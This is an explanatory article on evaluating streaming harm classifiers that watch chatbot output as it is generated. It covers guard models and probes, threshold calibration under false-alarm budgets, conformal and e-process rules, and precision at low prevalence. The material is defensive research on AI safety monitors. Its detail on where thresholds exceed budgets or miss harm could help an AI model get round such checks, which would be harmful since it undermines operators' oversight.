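# Evaluating streaming harm classifiers under a fixed flagging or withholding budget

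## What a streaming harm classifier does and what a budget limits

A streaming harm classifier scores a generative AI model's output while the model is still producing it, so that a system can stop a harmful answer before the user has seen all of it. Companies that run chatbots use these classifiers as a second safeguard, in addition to training the model to refuse harmful requests. The classifier gives each partial answer a score, and the operator chooses a cut-off above which the system acts. A common method is to fix a budget in advance, for example interrupting at most 5% of harmless answers, and set the cut-off to stay within it. The share of harmful answers that the system catches then depends on both the size of the budget and the quality of the classifier.

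### Why a check on the finished text comes too late

A large language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing each from the user's prompt and the tokens before it. Most chat products display the tokens as the model produces them. An output delivered this way is called a stream.

Many moderation tools judge complete texts. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem with applying such a tool to streamed answers. If the system shows the answer as it is generated and checks it at the end, the user has already read any harmful content the check finds. If it withholds the answer until the check is done, every user has to wait, even those with harmless requests. Stopping a harmful answer midway can still keep the user from seeing much of the harm, because the harm is usually spread through the answer. In the paper's dataset,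 46% of the sentences in harmful answers to harmful prompts were harmful, and the harmful words were spread roughly evenly along the length of the answers.

*SentGuard* (2026) describes a compromise between the two. Its system buffers tokens until a sentence is complete, checks the sentence while the model keeps writing, and releases it only if it passes. The user therefore sees text about a sentence behind what the model is writing.

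### Three designs

The simplest way to watch a stream is to run a guard model, a separate language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, repeatedly on the growing answer. This takes a lot of computation because the guard rereads the earlier text at every check. In tests for *AERIC* (2026), a study of a much lighter kind of classifier, running two ordinary guards, ShieldGemma and WildGuard, after every eighth token raised the average time to produce an answer by 159% and 217%, respectively. Guards that write out their verdict as text need even more computation. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) points out that writing a label at every token multiplies the computation by the length of the label.

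Accuracy also suffers when a guard trained on complete answers is applied to partial ones, because it was not trained to judge them. Li and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on complete answers, then applied it token by token to the same kind of answers. The share of harmless answers it wrongly flagged rose from about 7% on complete text to about 37% token by token. The share of harmful answers it caught also rose, from 92% to 98%, which would have looked like an improvement if only that figure had been reported.

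A guard built to read a stream is still a separate model, but it avoids the rereading by processing each new token once and keeping its intermediate results for earlier tokens in memory. Qwen3Guard-Stream, described in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), works this way, with small classification heads that give a verdict at every token. *HaloGuard 2.0* explains that a causal language model's internal state at any position depends only on the text up to that position, so one pass through an answer yields a verdict at every position, based on the text so far. Most streaming guards learn to recognise the point at which the text has already become unsafe, but in *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) train theirs to estimate how harmful the likely continuations are.

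Running a second model still takes time and memory. In *Run One, Get Two*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) paired Qwen3Guard-Stream with a text generator of the same size on one graphics card. The time per token rose by 84 to 89%, and the guard used about 2 GiB of extra memory for a long conversation.

A probe is a small classifier that needs no second model because its input is the generator's own hidden states, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes while producing the next token. In *ShieldHead*, Xuan, Mao and colleagues (2025) attached a probe to the last layer of a dialogue model and measured 0.4 milliseconds per token for the probe and 48 for the model to produce the token. The probe in *AERIC* has 387 trainable parameters and slowed generation by 2.3%, while Qwen3Guard-Stream slowed it by 79% on the same prompts and hardware.

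However, a probe needs access to the generator's internals and, as Kavumba and colleagues note, is tied to one architecture and one version of the model. The hidden states also serve to predict the next token, so they may not separate harmful from harmless text well. Zibakhsh and colleagues found that the recall of the probe from the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) on harmful answers was nearly 13 percentage points lower than that of Qwen3Guard-Stream. Their own design is a compromise between a probe and a separate guard model. It trains small additions to the generator's upper layers and shares everything else. It came within about a percentage point of Qwen3Guard-Stream and added 3.5% to the time per token. They tested it on only one generator, with 0.6 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the result holds for others.

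### From scores to rates

All three designs output a score for the answer so far, and a higher score means that harm is more likely. The classifier raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) writes the score at token *t* as *s<sub>t</sub>* and the threshold as *τ*. The alarm falls on the first *t* at which *s<sub>t</sub>* ≥ *τ*, and a stream without such a token has no alarm.

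Most of the usual measures do not depend on where in the stream the alarm comes. The evaluation in *NExT-Guard* (2026), for example, counts an answer as unsafe if the classifier triggers at any time. Under the one-token rule, this happens exactly when the highest score in the stream reaches the threshold. Some classifiers have stricter rules. Qwen3Guard-Stream requires two unsafe verdicts in a row, and the classifier of Li and colleagues requires *k* harmful tokens.

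Suppose a test contains *H* harmful and *S* safe streams, and the classifier raises an alarm on *a* of the harmful and *b* of the safe ones. The common measures are then:

- Detection rate, also called recall or true-positive rate: *a*/*H*.
- False-alarm rate, also called false-positive rate: *b*/*S*.
- Flag rate, the share of all streams with an alarm: (*a* + *b*)/(*H* + *S*).
- Precision, the share of alarms that fall on harmful streams: *a*/(*a* + *b*).
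- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, which works out as 2*a*/(*a* + *b* + *H*). It is high only if both are high.

An invented test with ten streams shows how these move. The highest scores are:

| Streams | Highest score in each |
|---|---|
| Safe | 0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45, 0.70 |
| Harmful | 0.25, 0.55, 0.65, 0.80, 0.95 |

With a threshold of 0.75, only the two highest-scoring harmful streams set off an alarm. Lowering the threshold to 0.60 adds the harmful stream at 0.65 and the safe one at 0.70. Lowering it to 0.40 adds one more harmful stream and one more safe one.

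| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Flag rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2/5 = 40% | 0/5 = 0% | 2/10 = 20% | 2/2 = 100% | 0.57 |
| 0.60 | 3/5 = 60% | 1/5 = 20% | 4/10 = 40% | 3/4 = 75% | 0.67 |
| 0.40 | 4/5 = 80% | 2/5 = 40% | 6/10 = 60% | 4/6 = 67% | 0.73 |

The detection rate doubled from the first row to the last with the same classifier. Lowering the threshold can add alarms but never remove them, so neither the detection rate nor the false-alarm rate can fall. One rate can rise while the other stays the same. At 0.50, this classifier would catch four harmful streams, one more than at 0.60, and the false-alarm rate would still be 20%. A stricter alarm rule has the same effect as a higher threshold. When Li and colleagues raised the number of harmful tokens required for an alarm, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall fell from about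 0.99 to 0.91.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful stream has a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Five harmful and five safe streams make 25 pairs. The harmful stream at 0.25 outscores two of the safe ones, those at 0.55 and 0.65 outscore four each, and those at 0.80 and 0.95 outscore all five. The harmful stream therefore has the higher score in 20 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. This value is the same in every row of the table because moving the threshold does not change the order of the scores.

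AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, also covers all thresholds, but it averages precision. To compute it, one goes down the list from the highest score and records the precision at each harmful stream. Here the values are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/8, and their mean is about 0.84. Unlike AUROC, AUPRC depends on how common harm is in the test set, as do the flag rate, precision and F1. Half of the ten invented streams are harmful, far more than in ordinary traffic.

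Both areas require one score per stream, and researchers choose it differently. De Negri and colleagues use the stream's highest score, which matches the alarm rule. *AERIC* uses the smoothed score at the last token, so its AUROC measures how well it ranks finished answers and only indirectly reflects the alarms raised mid-stream.

### What a budget can limit

A budget is an upper limit fixed before the test. It can apply to at least three quantities, and the same percentage means something different for each.

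Research papers most often limit the false-alarm rate, which is the share of safe streams interrupted. Measuring it requires answers already labelled safe. Zibakhsh and colleagues had 1,703 such answers and allowed alarms on at most 5% or 1% of them, or 85 or 17 answers.

A company with live traffic and no labels can limit the flag rate instead, because measuring it doesn't require knowing which conversations are harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of defences against users who try to extract weapons information, set thresholds so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. In the ten invented streams, a 20% budget on false alarms permits an alarm on one safe stream, so the threshold can go down to 0.50 and the classifier catches four of the five harmful streams. A 20%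 budget on all traffic permits two alarms of any kind, so the threshold has to stay above 0.70 and the classifier catches two. When almost all traffic is harmless, the two budgets nearly coincide, because almost every stream that counts towards the flag rate is safe.

A budget can also limit the number of closer checks. An alarm then sends the answer to a slower, more accurate classifier instead of stopping it. *PGuard* (2026) describes a probe that runs on all traffic and an external guard that checks whatever the probe flags. In the system of Cunningham and colleagues, the probe sent about 5.5% of production traffic to a second classifier that uses more computation. The system as a whole flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal, or about one in 110 of the exchanges the probe had sent on. A false alarm by the probe uses computing time, but the user may never notice it, so the probe's threshold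 can be much lower than if every alarm ended an answer. With the ten streams and a budget of four closer checks, the threshold could be 0.60. Three harmful streams and one safe one would go to the second classifier, which might well let the safe one through.

A budget can also limit the opposite error. De Negri and colleagues remark that for harmful content a miss can be worse than a false alarm, in which case one may fix the share of harmful streams missed and accept whatever false-alarm rate results. Many published thresholds, however, were not set by a budget. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of the two error rates. *PGuard* reports that its variants intercepted between 2.3% and 2.8% of answers in ordinary harmless text traffic, but it measured this rate after the thresholds were set. A false-alarm rate of 2.5% in a results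 table can therefore be either a limit set in advance or a measured outcome, and the two should be interpreted differently.

Withheld tokens are the answer tokens that the user would have seen without the classifier but did not see because an alarm came first. If an answer would have run to 60 tokens and the system stops it after showing 20, it has withheld 40. The number of withheld tokens is nearly always a measured result rather than a limit set in advance. *AERIC* reports this number under a 10% budget, which allowed alarms on at most 10% of the safe streams in a calibration set. The number of withheld tokens then depended on where the alarms fell. On the same 320 harmful requests, and with the same 10% limit, the average was 32.5 tokens when one model wrote the answers and 23.5 when another did. A budget could instead limit the tokens themselves, for instance by allowing an average loss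 of two tokens per safe answer. Cutting off a safe answer in its last line would then use much less of the budget than cutting it off in its first, whereas a limit on false alarms counts both the same.

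## How a threshold is calculated from a budget

To turn a budget into a threshold, an operator scores a calibration set of safe streams and counts how many would set off an alarm at each possible threshold. The operator has to count streams rather than tokens because a classifier that scores every token has hundreds of chances to interrupt a single answer.

### Per-token and per-stream rates

Suppose each token of a safe stream has a 0.1% chance of setting off a false alarm, independently of the others. A 500-token stream then has a 0.999<sup>500</sup>, or about 61%, chance of finishing without one, so the classifier interrupts about 39% of these streams. To interrupt only 5%, it would need a false-alarm chance of about 0.01% per token.

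Real scores are correlated because neighbouring scores come from almost the same text. High scores tend to cluster, and a cluster causes only one alarm. If all 500 scores always crossed the threshold together, the per-stream rate would be 0.1%. With any correlation, the rate is at most 500 × 0.1% = 50%. The 39% therefore shows only the direction of the effect, and measuring the actual rate requires scoring whole safe streams.

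Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) show in *E-valuator* that a monitor can exceed its false-alarm limit over a whole run when the limit is applied to each step separately. They monitored AI agents working through multi-step tasks and tried to stop the runs that would end in a wrong answer. A verifier model estimated the probability of success after each step, and one simple monitor stopped a run as soon as this estimate fell below α, the false-alarm rate the user was willing to accept. On HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, with α at 40%, this monitor stopped 60% of the runs that would have succeeded. Adjusting the estimates to match observed success rates did not reliably keep the monitor within its limit either, because an estimate can be right on average at every step and still fall too low at some point in many successful runs.

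Length matters for the same reason. Suppose again that tokens are independent, and that half of all safe answers have 100 tokens and half have 1,000. A threshold that interrupts 5% of these answers interrupts about 1% of the short ones and 9% of the long ones. A threshold calibrated only on short answers would be too low for long ones. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026), a study of detecting groups of software agents that jointly probe a network, therefore claims to control its false-alarm rate only for complete streams of comparable length.

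Under the one-token rule, calibration needs only one number from each safe stream, its highest score.

### The lowest threshold the budget allows

Let *F*(*τ*) be the false-alarm rate at threshold *τ*, *D*(*τ*) the detection rate, and *B* the budget. The constrained rule is to choose the *τ* that maximises *D*(*τ*) subject to *F*(*τ*) ≤ *B*. *AERIC*, for example, uses this rule.

For a classifier with a single score, the solution is the lowest threshold with *F*(*τ*) ≤ *B*. Lowering the threshold never removes an alarm, so this threshold detects at least as many harmful streams as any other within the budget.

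The condition *F*(*τ*) ≤ *B* does not depend on harmful examples, so they do not affect the threshold. In the invented test with ten streams, the classifier caught four of the five harmful streams under a 20% false-alarm budget. If all five had scored 0.10, the threshold would have been the same and the classifier would have caught none of them.

An operator can also set several limits at once. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) describes a detector that should raise an alarm when a stream contains attacks from a source not seen before. The detector has one cap for streams from a single known source and another for streams that switch between known sources. Its threshold is the lowest value, from a list fixed in advance, that satisfies both caps, so the stricter cap determines the threshold.

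A classifier with few distinct scores may be unable to use its whole budget. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked two general-purpose language models to rate how likely an email was to be phishing. Each email got a single score rather than a stream of scores, but the threshold is calculated the same way. One of the models, GPT-4o, used only ten different values. Budgets of 0.1% and 1% led to the same threshold, which flagged 0.1% of the legitimate emails and caught 56% of the unwanted ones. A 5% budget allowed the next lower threshold, which flagged 1.5% of the legitimate emails and caught 89% of the unwanted ones. Averaging three randomly varying ratings per email produced 105 distinct values. With a 1% budget, the system then flagged 0.5% of the legitimate emails and caught 73% of the unwanted ones.

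Shared scores can also cause an overshoot. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the emails only 11 distinct scores, and a threshold chosen on validation emails for a 1% budget flagged 4% of the legitimate test emails. The validation set had 1,705 legitimate emails, too many for chance to explain a fourfold error. Many emails probably shared the threshold score. A system that flags scores *at or above* the threshold flags all of those emails, while one that flags only scores *above* it flags none of them. The difference is negligible when scores are finely graded.

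### The conformal rule

The constrained rule keeps the false-alarm rate within the budget on the calibration set, but an operator cares about new streams. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that rank a new example against earlier ones, supplies a small correction. Take *n* safe streams, sort their highest scores from lowest to highest, and use as the threshold the score in position

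*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉,

where *α* is the budget and the brackets mean rounding up. The system raises an alarm when a new stream's score exceeds this value. Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, calibrate a guard for generated video in this way.

With 199 safe streams and a 10% budget, *k* = 200 × 0.90 = 180. The threshold is the 180th smallest score, and 19 calibration streams score above it. With a 5% budget, *k* = 190 and 9 streams score above the threshold.

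If a new safe stream comes from the same source as the 199 calibration streams, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the joint ranking. It exceeds the 180th smallest calibration score only if it takes one of the top 20 places, which has a probability of 20/200 = 10%.

The correction is small. The constrained rule allows up to *nα* calibration alarms, rounded down, and the conformal rule allows the same number or one fewer. With 250 safe streams and a 10% budget, the constrained rule allows 25 alarms and the conformal rule allows 24.

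Position *k* cannot be larger than *n*, so *n* must be at least 1/*α* − 1, which is 99 safe streams for a 1% budget and 999 for a 0.1% budget. At this minimum, the threshold is the highest score in the calibration set, so a single unusual answer determines it. With fewer streams, the guarantee holds only if the classifier never raises an alarm.

The guarantee depends on two assumptions. The calibration streams and the new safe streams must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. This assumption fails if the traffic later changes. The classifier and its alarm rule must also be fixed before calibration. If a team has trained the classifier on the calibration streams, the classifier may score those streams lower than new safe streams, which would make the threshold too low.

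One calibration set can provide thresholds for several actions. Bista and colleagues give each new email a *p*-value, which is one plus the number of calibration scores at least as high as the email's score, divided by *n* + 1. Flagging emails with a *p*-value of at most *α* is equivalent to the conformal rule. Their system clears an email automatically if its *p*-value is above 0.10, sends it to an analyst or a specialist if the value is lower, and blocks it only at 0.005 or below. A streaming system could use a higher *p*-value limit for a closer check and a lower one for stopping the answer.

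### How far the actual rate can be from the budget

The conformal guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. An operator has only one set, and the true false-alarm rate of the resulting threshold may be higher or lower than *α*. For finely graded scores, the standard deviation of this rate across sets is about √(*α*(1 − *α*)/(*n* + 2)). With 199 calibration streams and a 10% budget, that is 2.1 percentage points, and almost half of all calibration sets would give a true rate above 10%.

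*Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) shows this variation in an experiment on detecting watermarks, hidden marks that identify machine-generated content. The experiment used 20 random splits into 200 calibration and 800 test examples. With a nominal 5% budget, the false-positive rate on the test examples ranged from about 2.4% to 8.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. If all the examples in each split were unmarked, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. The share of marked content detected varied more, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points around a mean of 78%. Two detectors compared on one split each could therefore differ by several points solely because of their calibration sets.

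The same uncertainty affects a measured rate. Suppose a classifier flags 25 of 250 safe streams in a test, or 10%. The standard error is √(0.10 × 0.90/250), about 1.9 percentage points, and the normal approximation gives a 95% interval of 6.3% to 13.7%. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small rates, runs from 6.9% to 14.3%. The true rate could therefore be well above or well below a 10% budget. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many streams.

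This calculation assumes that the 250 streams are new. If the operator chose the threshold so that exactly 25 of them would set off an alarm, the count is not evidence that the threshold meets the budget. Its true alarm rate is still uncertain by about the same amount, with a 95% range of roughly 7% to 14%.

An operator who wants more than a guarantee on average can use the stricter rule of Sadhuka and colleagues. Under this rule, the chance of drawing a calibration set whose threshold has a true false-alarm rate above *α* is at most *δ*. The threshold is again one of the sorted highest scores, but at a higher position. That position is the lowest *k* for which the probability that a binomial variable with *n* trials and success probability 1 − *α* reaches *k* or more is at most *δ*. The rule requires at least log *δ*/log(1 − *α*) safe streams. The table compares the two rules for 199 safe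 streams, with *δ* = 5%.

| Budget | Conformal rule: calibration alarms allowed | Stricter rule: calibration alarms allowed | Conformal rule: fewest safe streams | Stricter rule: fewest safe streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19 | 12 | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 9 | 4 | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 1 | No valid threshold | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | No valid threshold | No valid threshold | 999 | 2,995 |

The stricter rule detects somewhat fewer harmful streams because its threshold is higher. *SwarmReconGuard* uses the conformal rule with 299 safe streams and a 1% budget, so its threshold is the 297th smallest score. Those 299 streams are just enough for the stricter rule, which would set the threshold at the highest score.

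Bista and colleagues recommend using at least 1,000 legitimate examples to set the threshold. They tested a 1% budget with a fine-tuned BERT model, a small language model that gave much finer scores than the two chatbots. With 100 calibration emails, the false-positive rate averaged 0.6% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, so some calibration sets produced thresholds that exceeded the budget. The standard deviation fell to 0.3 points with 500 emails and 0.2 with 1,000. However, they drew all of these samples from the same 2,000 emails, so the samples of 1,000 overlapped heavily, and results from independent samples of that size would vary more.

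### E-processes and the threshold 1/*α*

The rules so far need safe streams to find the threshold. In theory, an e-process makes this unnecessary. It is a running measure of the evidence that a stream is harmful. It works like the capital of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets on harm after each token, at odds that would be fair if the stream were safe. If the stream is safe, the expected capital is at most 1 whenever the gambler decides to stop.

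By Ville's inequality, the chance that the capital *ever* reaches 1/*α* in a safe stream is at most *α*. If the capital reached 1/*α* in a larger share of safe streams, the gambler could stop there each time and have more than 1 unit on average, which is impossible at fair odds. The threshold is therefore 20 for a 5% budget and 100 for a 1% budget, however long the stream is.

The threshold applies to the e-process and not to the classifier's own score. Sadhuka and colleagues build the e-process from the ratio

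*M<sub>t</sub>* = *p*<sub>harmful</sub>(*s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s<sub>t</sub>*) / *p*<sub>safe</sub>(*s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s<sub>t</sub>*),

which compares how probable the scores so far are in harmful and in safe streams. (In their own experiments, failed and successful runs take these places.) If three successive scores are each three times as probable in a harmful stream, given the scores before them, *M* goes from 1 to 3, 9 and 27, and the third score sets off an alarm under a 5% budget. Of all e-processes, this ratio has the fastest expected growth in its logarithm when the stream is harmful, so it tends to reach the threshold early.

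Nobody knows the two probabilities exactly, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate their ratio by training a small classifier for each step. An estimated ratio need not satisfy Ville's inequality. On HotpotQA, with a 40% budget, the estimated ratio with a randomised version of the 1/*α* threshold stopped 41% of successful runs, and it also exceeded the budget on a mathematics dataset. Their recommended method keeps the ratio but sets its threshold with the stricter calibration rule. On HotpotQA, this method stopped 31% of successful runs and 78% of failing ones, while the same rule applied directly to the verifier's scores stopped 12% and 36%. Sadhuka and colleagues attribute the difference to the ratio. Both monitors had the same nominal budget, but the ratio-based one used much more of it, so some of the gap in detection may come from its higher false-alarm rate.

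*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) applies Ville's inequality to a more familiar score, the probability that the finished answer will be safe given the text so far. The system removes candidate tokens that would push this probability below a cut-off *c*. A false alarm occurs when it changes an answer that would have been safe. If every prompt has a 90% chance of a safe answer, the share of safe answers changed is at most *c*/(1 − *c*) × 0.1/0.9, which is 11% for *c* = 0.5 and just under 5% for *c* = 0.3. The bound requires the true probabilities, but a trained model only estimates them, so the paper also uses conformal calibration on safe answers.

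### Simple thresholds compared with e-processes

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested whether e-processes justify their added complexity. They compared four monitors that received the same scores and calibration set. Two applied a single threshold to the raw score. One threshold keeps the false-alarm rate within the budget on average over calibration sets, like the conformal rule, and the other does so with high probability. The remaining two monitors used versions of Sadhuka and colleagues' method, one with the fixed threshold 1/*α* and one with a calibrated threshold.

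The experiments covered wrong answers as well as harmful ones. For wrong answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B solved mathematics problems step by step, and a separate model scored each step. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 90% of its solutions right, and Mistral-7B got 26%. The harm experiments used two datasets. The first was a collection of conversations in which people had tried to make a model misbehave, and the guard model Llama Guard scored each conversation after every turn. The second was FineHarm, which Li and colleagues built for their Streaming Content Monitor. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of that monitor scored the answers token by token.

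The three monitors with calibrated thresholds met their guarantees in every experiment. The monitor with the fixed threshold 1/*α* had the highest detection rate on the mathematics problems at small budgets, but its false-alarm rate was over the limit on Mistral's solutions at the two smallest budgets, 5% and 10%.

The calibrated e-process caught the largest share of harmful conversations with Llama Guard's scores, while the simple thresholds caught the largest share on FineHarm. The choice of classifier affected detection more than the choice of approach. Detection was close to 100% on FineHarm, where the scoring model had been trained on the same kind of data, and stayed below 80% with Llama Guard. On Mistral's mathematics solutions, Schirmer and colleagues also replaced the separate scoring model with the probability Mistral had already assigned to its least likely token in each step.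 With a budget of about 30%, detection fell from over 90% to around 50%.

The simple thresholds raised their correct alarms earlier than the e-processes did, about halfway through the solution on the mathematics problems. Sadhuka and colleagues had found the opposite. On mathematics problems with a 30% budget, their method stopped failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, while the alternatives took at least 6.8. The two studies used different models, and Schirmer and colleagues averaged only over the failures that each monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches difficult cases late in the stream looks slower than one that misses them. The comparison therefore does not settle which approach is faster, but it supports using a single calibrated threshold as the default, because the threshold is simpler and lost little or no detection.

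Schirmer and colleagues also reversed the calculation to limit the share of failures missed. They calibrated on harmful or incorrect streams and chose the highest threshold that kept the share missed within the limit. When they set a low limit on the mathematics problems, the false-alarm rate was high.

### Why a change to the alarm rule needs a new threshold

Most streaming systems do more than compare each score with a threshold. They may smooth the scores, wait for several harmful tokens, check only some positions or use a separate threshold for each type of harm. Each choice changes the number used to decide whether a stream sets off an alarm, which also changes the false-alarm rate.

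| Change, with thresholds left as they are | An alarm now depends on | False-alarm and detection rates |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging neighbouring scores | The highest average | Fall or stay the same |
| Requiring *k* harmful tokens | The *k*-th highest score | Fall or stay the same |
| Checking every *p* tokens | The highest score among those checked | Fall or stay the same |
| Adding a harm category | Any category reaching its own threshold | Rise or stay the same |

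**Smoothing.** An average cannot be higher than the highest score in it. If three neighbouring tokens score 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, their average is 0.4, so the isolated peak no longer sets off an alarm at a threshold of 0.5. The threshold can then be lowered until the false-alarm rate is back at the budget. Whether the classifier then detects more harm depends on whether high scores last longer in harmful streams than in safe ones. With a cumulative sum, which Cao and colleagues tried as an alternative, many moderate scores can add up to more than any single score, so a threshold set for single scores does not apply to the sum.

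**Several harmful tokens.** The Streaming Content Monitor flags an answer only after *k* harmful tokens, which Li and colleagues call the delay-*k* rule. A token counts as harmful if its score reaches a token-level threshold, and the *k* tokens need not be consecutive. In the invented case of a safe answer with 500 tokens, each with an independent 0.1% chance of reaching the threshold, the false-alarm rate falls from 39% for *k* = 1 to 9% for *k* = 2 and 1.4% for *k* = 3. With real scores the reduction is smaller, because one high score often follows another. Long safe answers are still more likely to reach *k* than short ones, because the count runs over the whole answer.

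Li and colleagues tried values of *k* from 1 to 10 and kept the one with the best F1 on validation data. They set no limit on the false-alarm rate, which followed from this choice. To stay within a budget, an operator would use safe streams to calculate a token-level threshold for each *k*. Many pairs of *k* and threshold would then meet the same budget, and the operator would need harmful examples to choose between them. This differs from the single-score case, where harmful examples had no influence. After choosing *k*, the operator should calculate the final threshold on fresh safe streams.

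**Checking at intervals.** The probe in *PGuard* can report a score once every *p* tokens to save computation. With *p* = 10, a 500-token answer has 50 checks, and if scores were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall from 39% to about 5%. Neighbouring scores are usually similar, so the real drop is probably much smaller. An alarm can also come up to nine tokens later. *PGuard* used *p* = 10 in its classification tests but used the score at every token to analyse how early the alarms came. These are different alarm rules, and the second produces at least as many false alarms as the first.

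**Separate thresholds per category.** *PGuard* distinguishes 29 categories of harm and flags a token if any category reaches its own threshold. If each category alone caused false alarms on 1% of safe streams, independently of the others, 25% of safe streams would have a false alarm. The budget has to apply to this total. The simplest way to stay within it is to divide the budget equally among the categories, but a 1% budget then leaves 0.034% for each, and the conformal rule would need at least 2,899 safe streams.

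The thresholds in *PGuard* also differ between models, between user requests and model answers, and between text and images. A model that handles both text and images has 116 thresholds. In one version, the threshold for drug crimes is 35% for text requests and 96% for text answers. Copying a threshold from one setting to another would therefore give an unknown false-alarm rate, even within the same model.

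Bista and colleagues recommend training the classifier, settling all its options on validation data, freezing it, calibrating it on separate legitimate examples and only then deploying it. After any change to the model or its prompt, they recommend scoring a fresh calibration set and recalculating the threshold.

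## Why a detection rate alone does not describe classification performance

A classifier with a fixed threshold has both a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, but papers often include only the detection rate in their headline results. The detection rate depends only on harmful streams. A classifier that raises an alarm at the first token of every stream therefore has the same 100% detection rate as a perfect classifier, even though it also interrupts every safe stream and the perfect classifier interrupts none. A test set without safe streams cannot show this difference, however many harmful streams it contains.

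### Balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy combines the two rates. It is the mean of the detection rate *D* and the share of safe streams left alone, which is 1 minus the false-alarm rate *F*:

balanced accuracy = (*D* + 1 − *F*)/2.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the percentage of safe streams that are not flagged. With 65% detection and 10% false alarms, it is (65% + 90%)/2 = 77.5%. With the same detection rate and 40% false alarms, it is (65% + 60%)/2 = 62.5%. A classifier that flags everything gets (100% + 0%)/2 = 50%, and so does one that flags nothing. A system that ignores the text and stops 65% of all streams at random also gets 50%, because on average it stops 65% of the harmful streams and 65% of the safe ones, so a 65% detection rate alone does not show that a classifier can recognise harm.

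Accuracy, the share of all streams classified correctly, is less useful because it depends on how many of the streams are harmful. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) warns that when most examples are harmless, accuracy can be high even if the classifier misses much of the risk. If 1% of streams are harmful, a classifier that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate, while one that detects 65% of harmful streams and raises false alarms on 10% of harmless ones is about 90% accurate.

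### Precision and prevalence

Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends on the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and the prevalence *π*, the share of streams that are harmful. Out of *N* streams, *πN* are harmful and the classifier catches *πND* of them. The other (1 − *π*)*N* are safe and the classifier flags (1 − *π*)*NF* of those. Dividing the correct alarms by all alarms gives

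precision = *πD* / (*πD* + (1 − *π*)*F*).

If 1% of 100,000 streams are harmful, a classifier with a 65% detection rate and a 10% false alarm rate catches 650 of the 1,000 harmful streams and interrupts 9,900 of the 99,000 safe ones. Only 650 of its 10,550 alarms, or about 6%, are correct. The table shows how precision changes with prevalence for five hypothetical classifiers, including this one.

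| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | Precision at 50% prevalence | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 10% | 77.5% | 87% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 65% | 40% | 62.5% | 62% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 40% | 77.5% | 70% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 56% | 1% | 77.5% | 98% | 36% | 5% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 1% | 0.1% |

Three of these classifiers have the same balanced accuracy, but at 1% prevalence their precision ranges from 2% to 36%. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the detection rate and the false-positive rate, whereas real traffic may contain a hundred or a thousand safe streams for each harmful one. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a study of software for detecting early oesophageal cancer, likewise argues that balanced accuracy can overstate how useful a system is in the clinic, because even a low false-positive rate can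 produce too many false alarms when the disease is rare.

When harm is rare, reducing false alarms improves precision much more than catching more harm does. At 1% prevalence and a 10% false-alarm rate, raising detection from 65% to 100% increases precision only from 6% to 9%. Keeping detection at 65% and cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% increases precision to 40%. For half of all alarms to be correct at 65% detection, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.66% at 1% prevalence and 0.065% at 0.1% prevalence.

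*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) applies this calculation to defences against impersonation with AI-generated media. A defence that left 99.9% of benign interactions alone had a precision of only 47.4% when one interaction in a thousand was an attack. A weaker defence's precision varied more than tenfold across the base rates considered, although its AUROC would have stayed the same. Operators rarely know the exact base rate, so the paper recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates.

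### Precision in tests of AI agents

Researchers who monitor AI agents have started to report this calculation. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can predict, from the harmless-looking early steps of an agent's plan, that the plan will end in an unethical act. Half of the plans in the benchmark end in one, but the paper recalculates precision for a prevalence of 8%, the approximate share of malicious requests in two collections of chatbot conversations. At that prevalence, a detector that catches 90% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 10% of benign ones has a precision of 44%.

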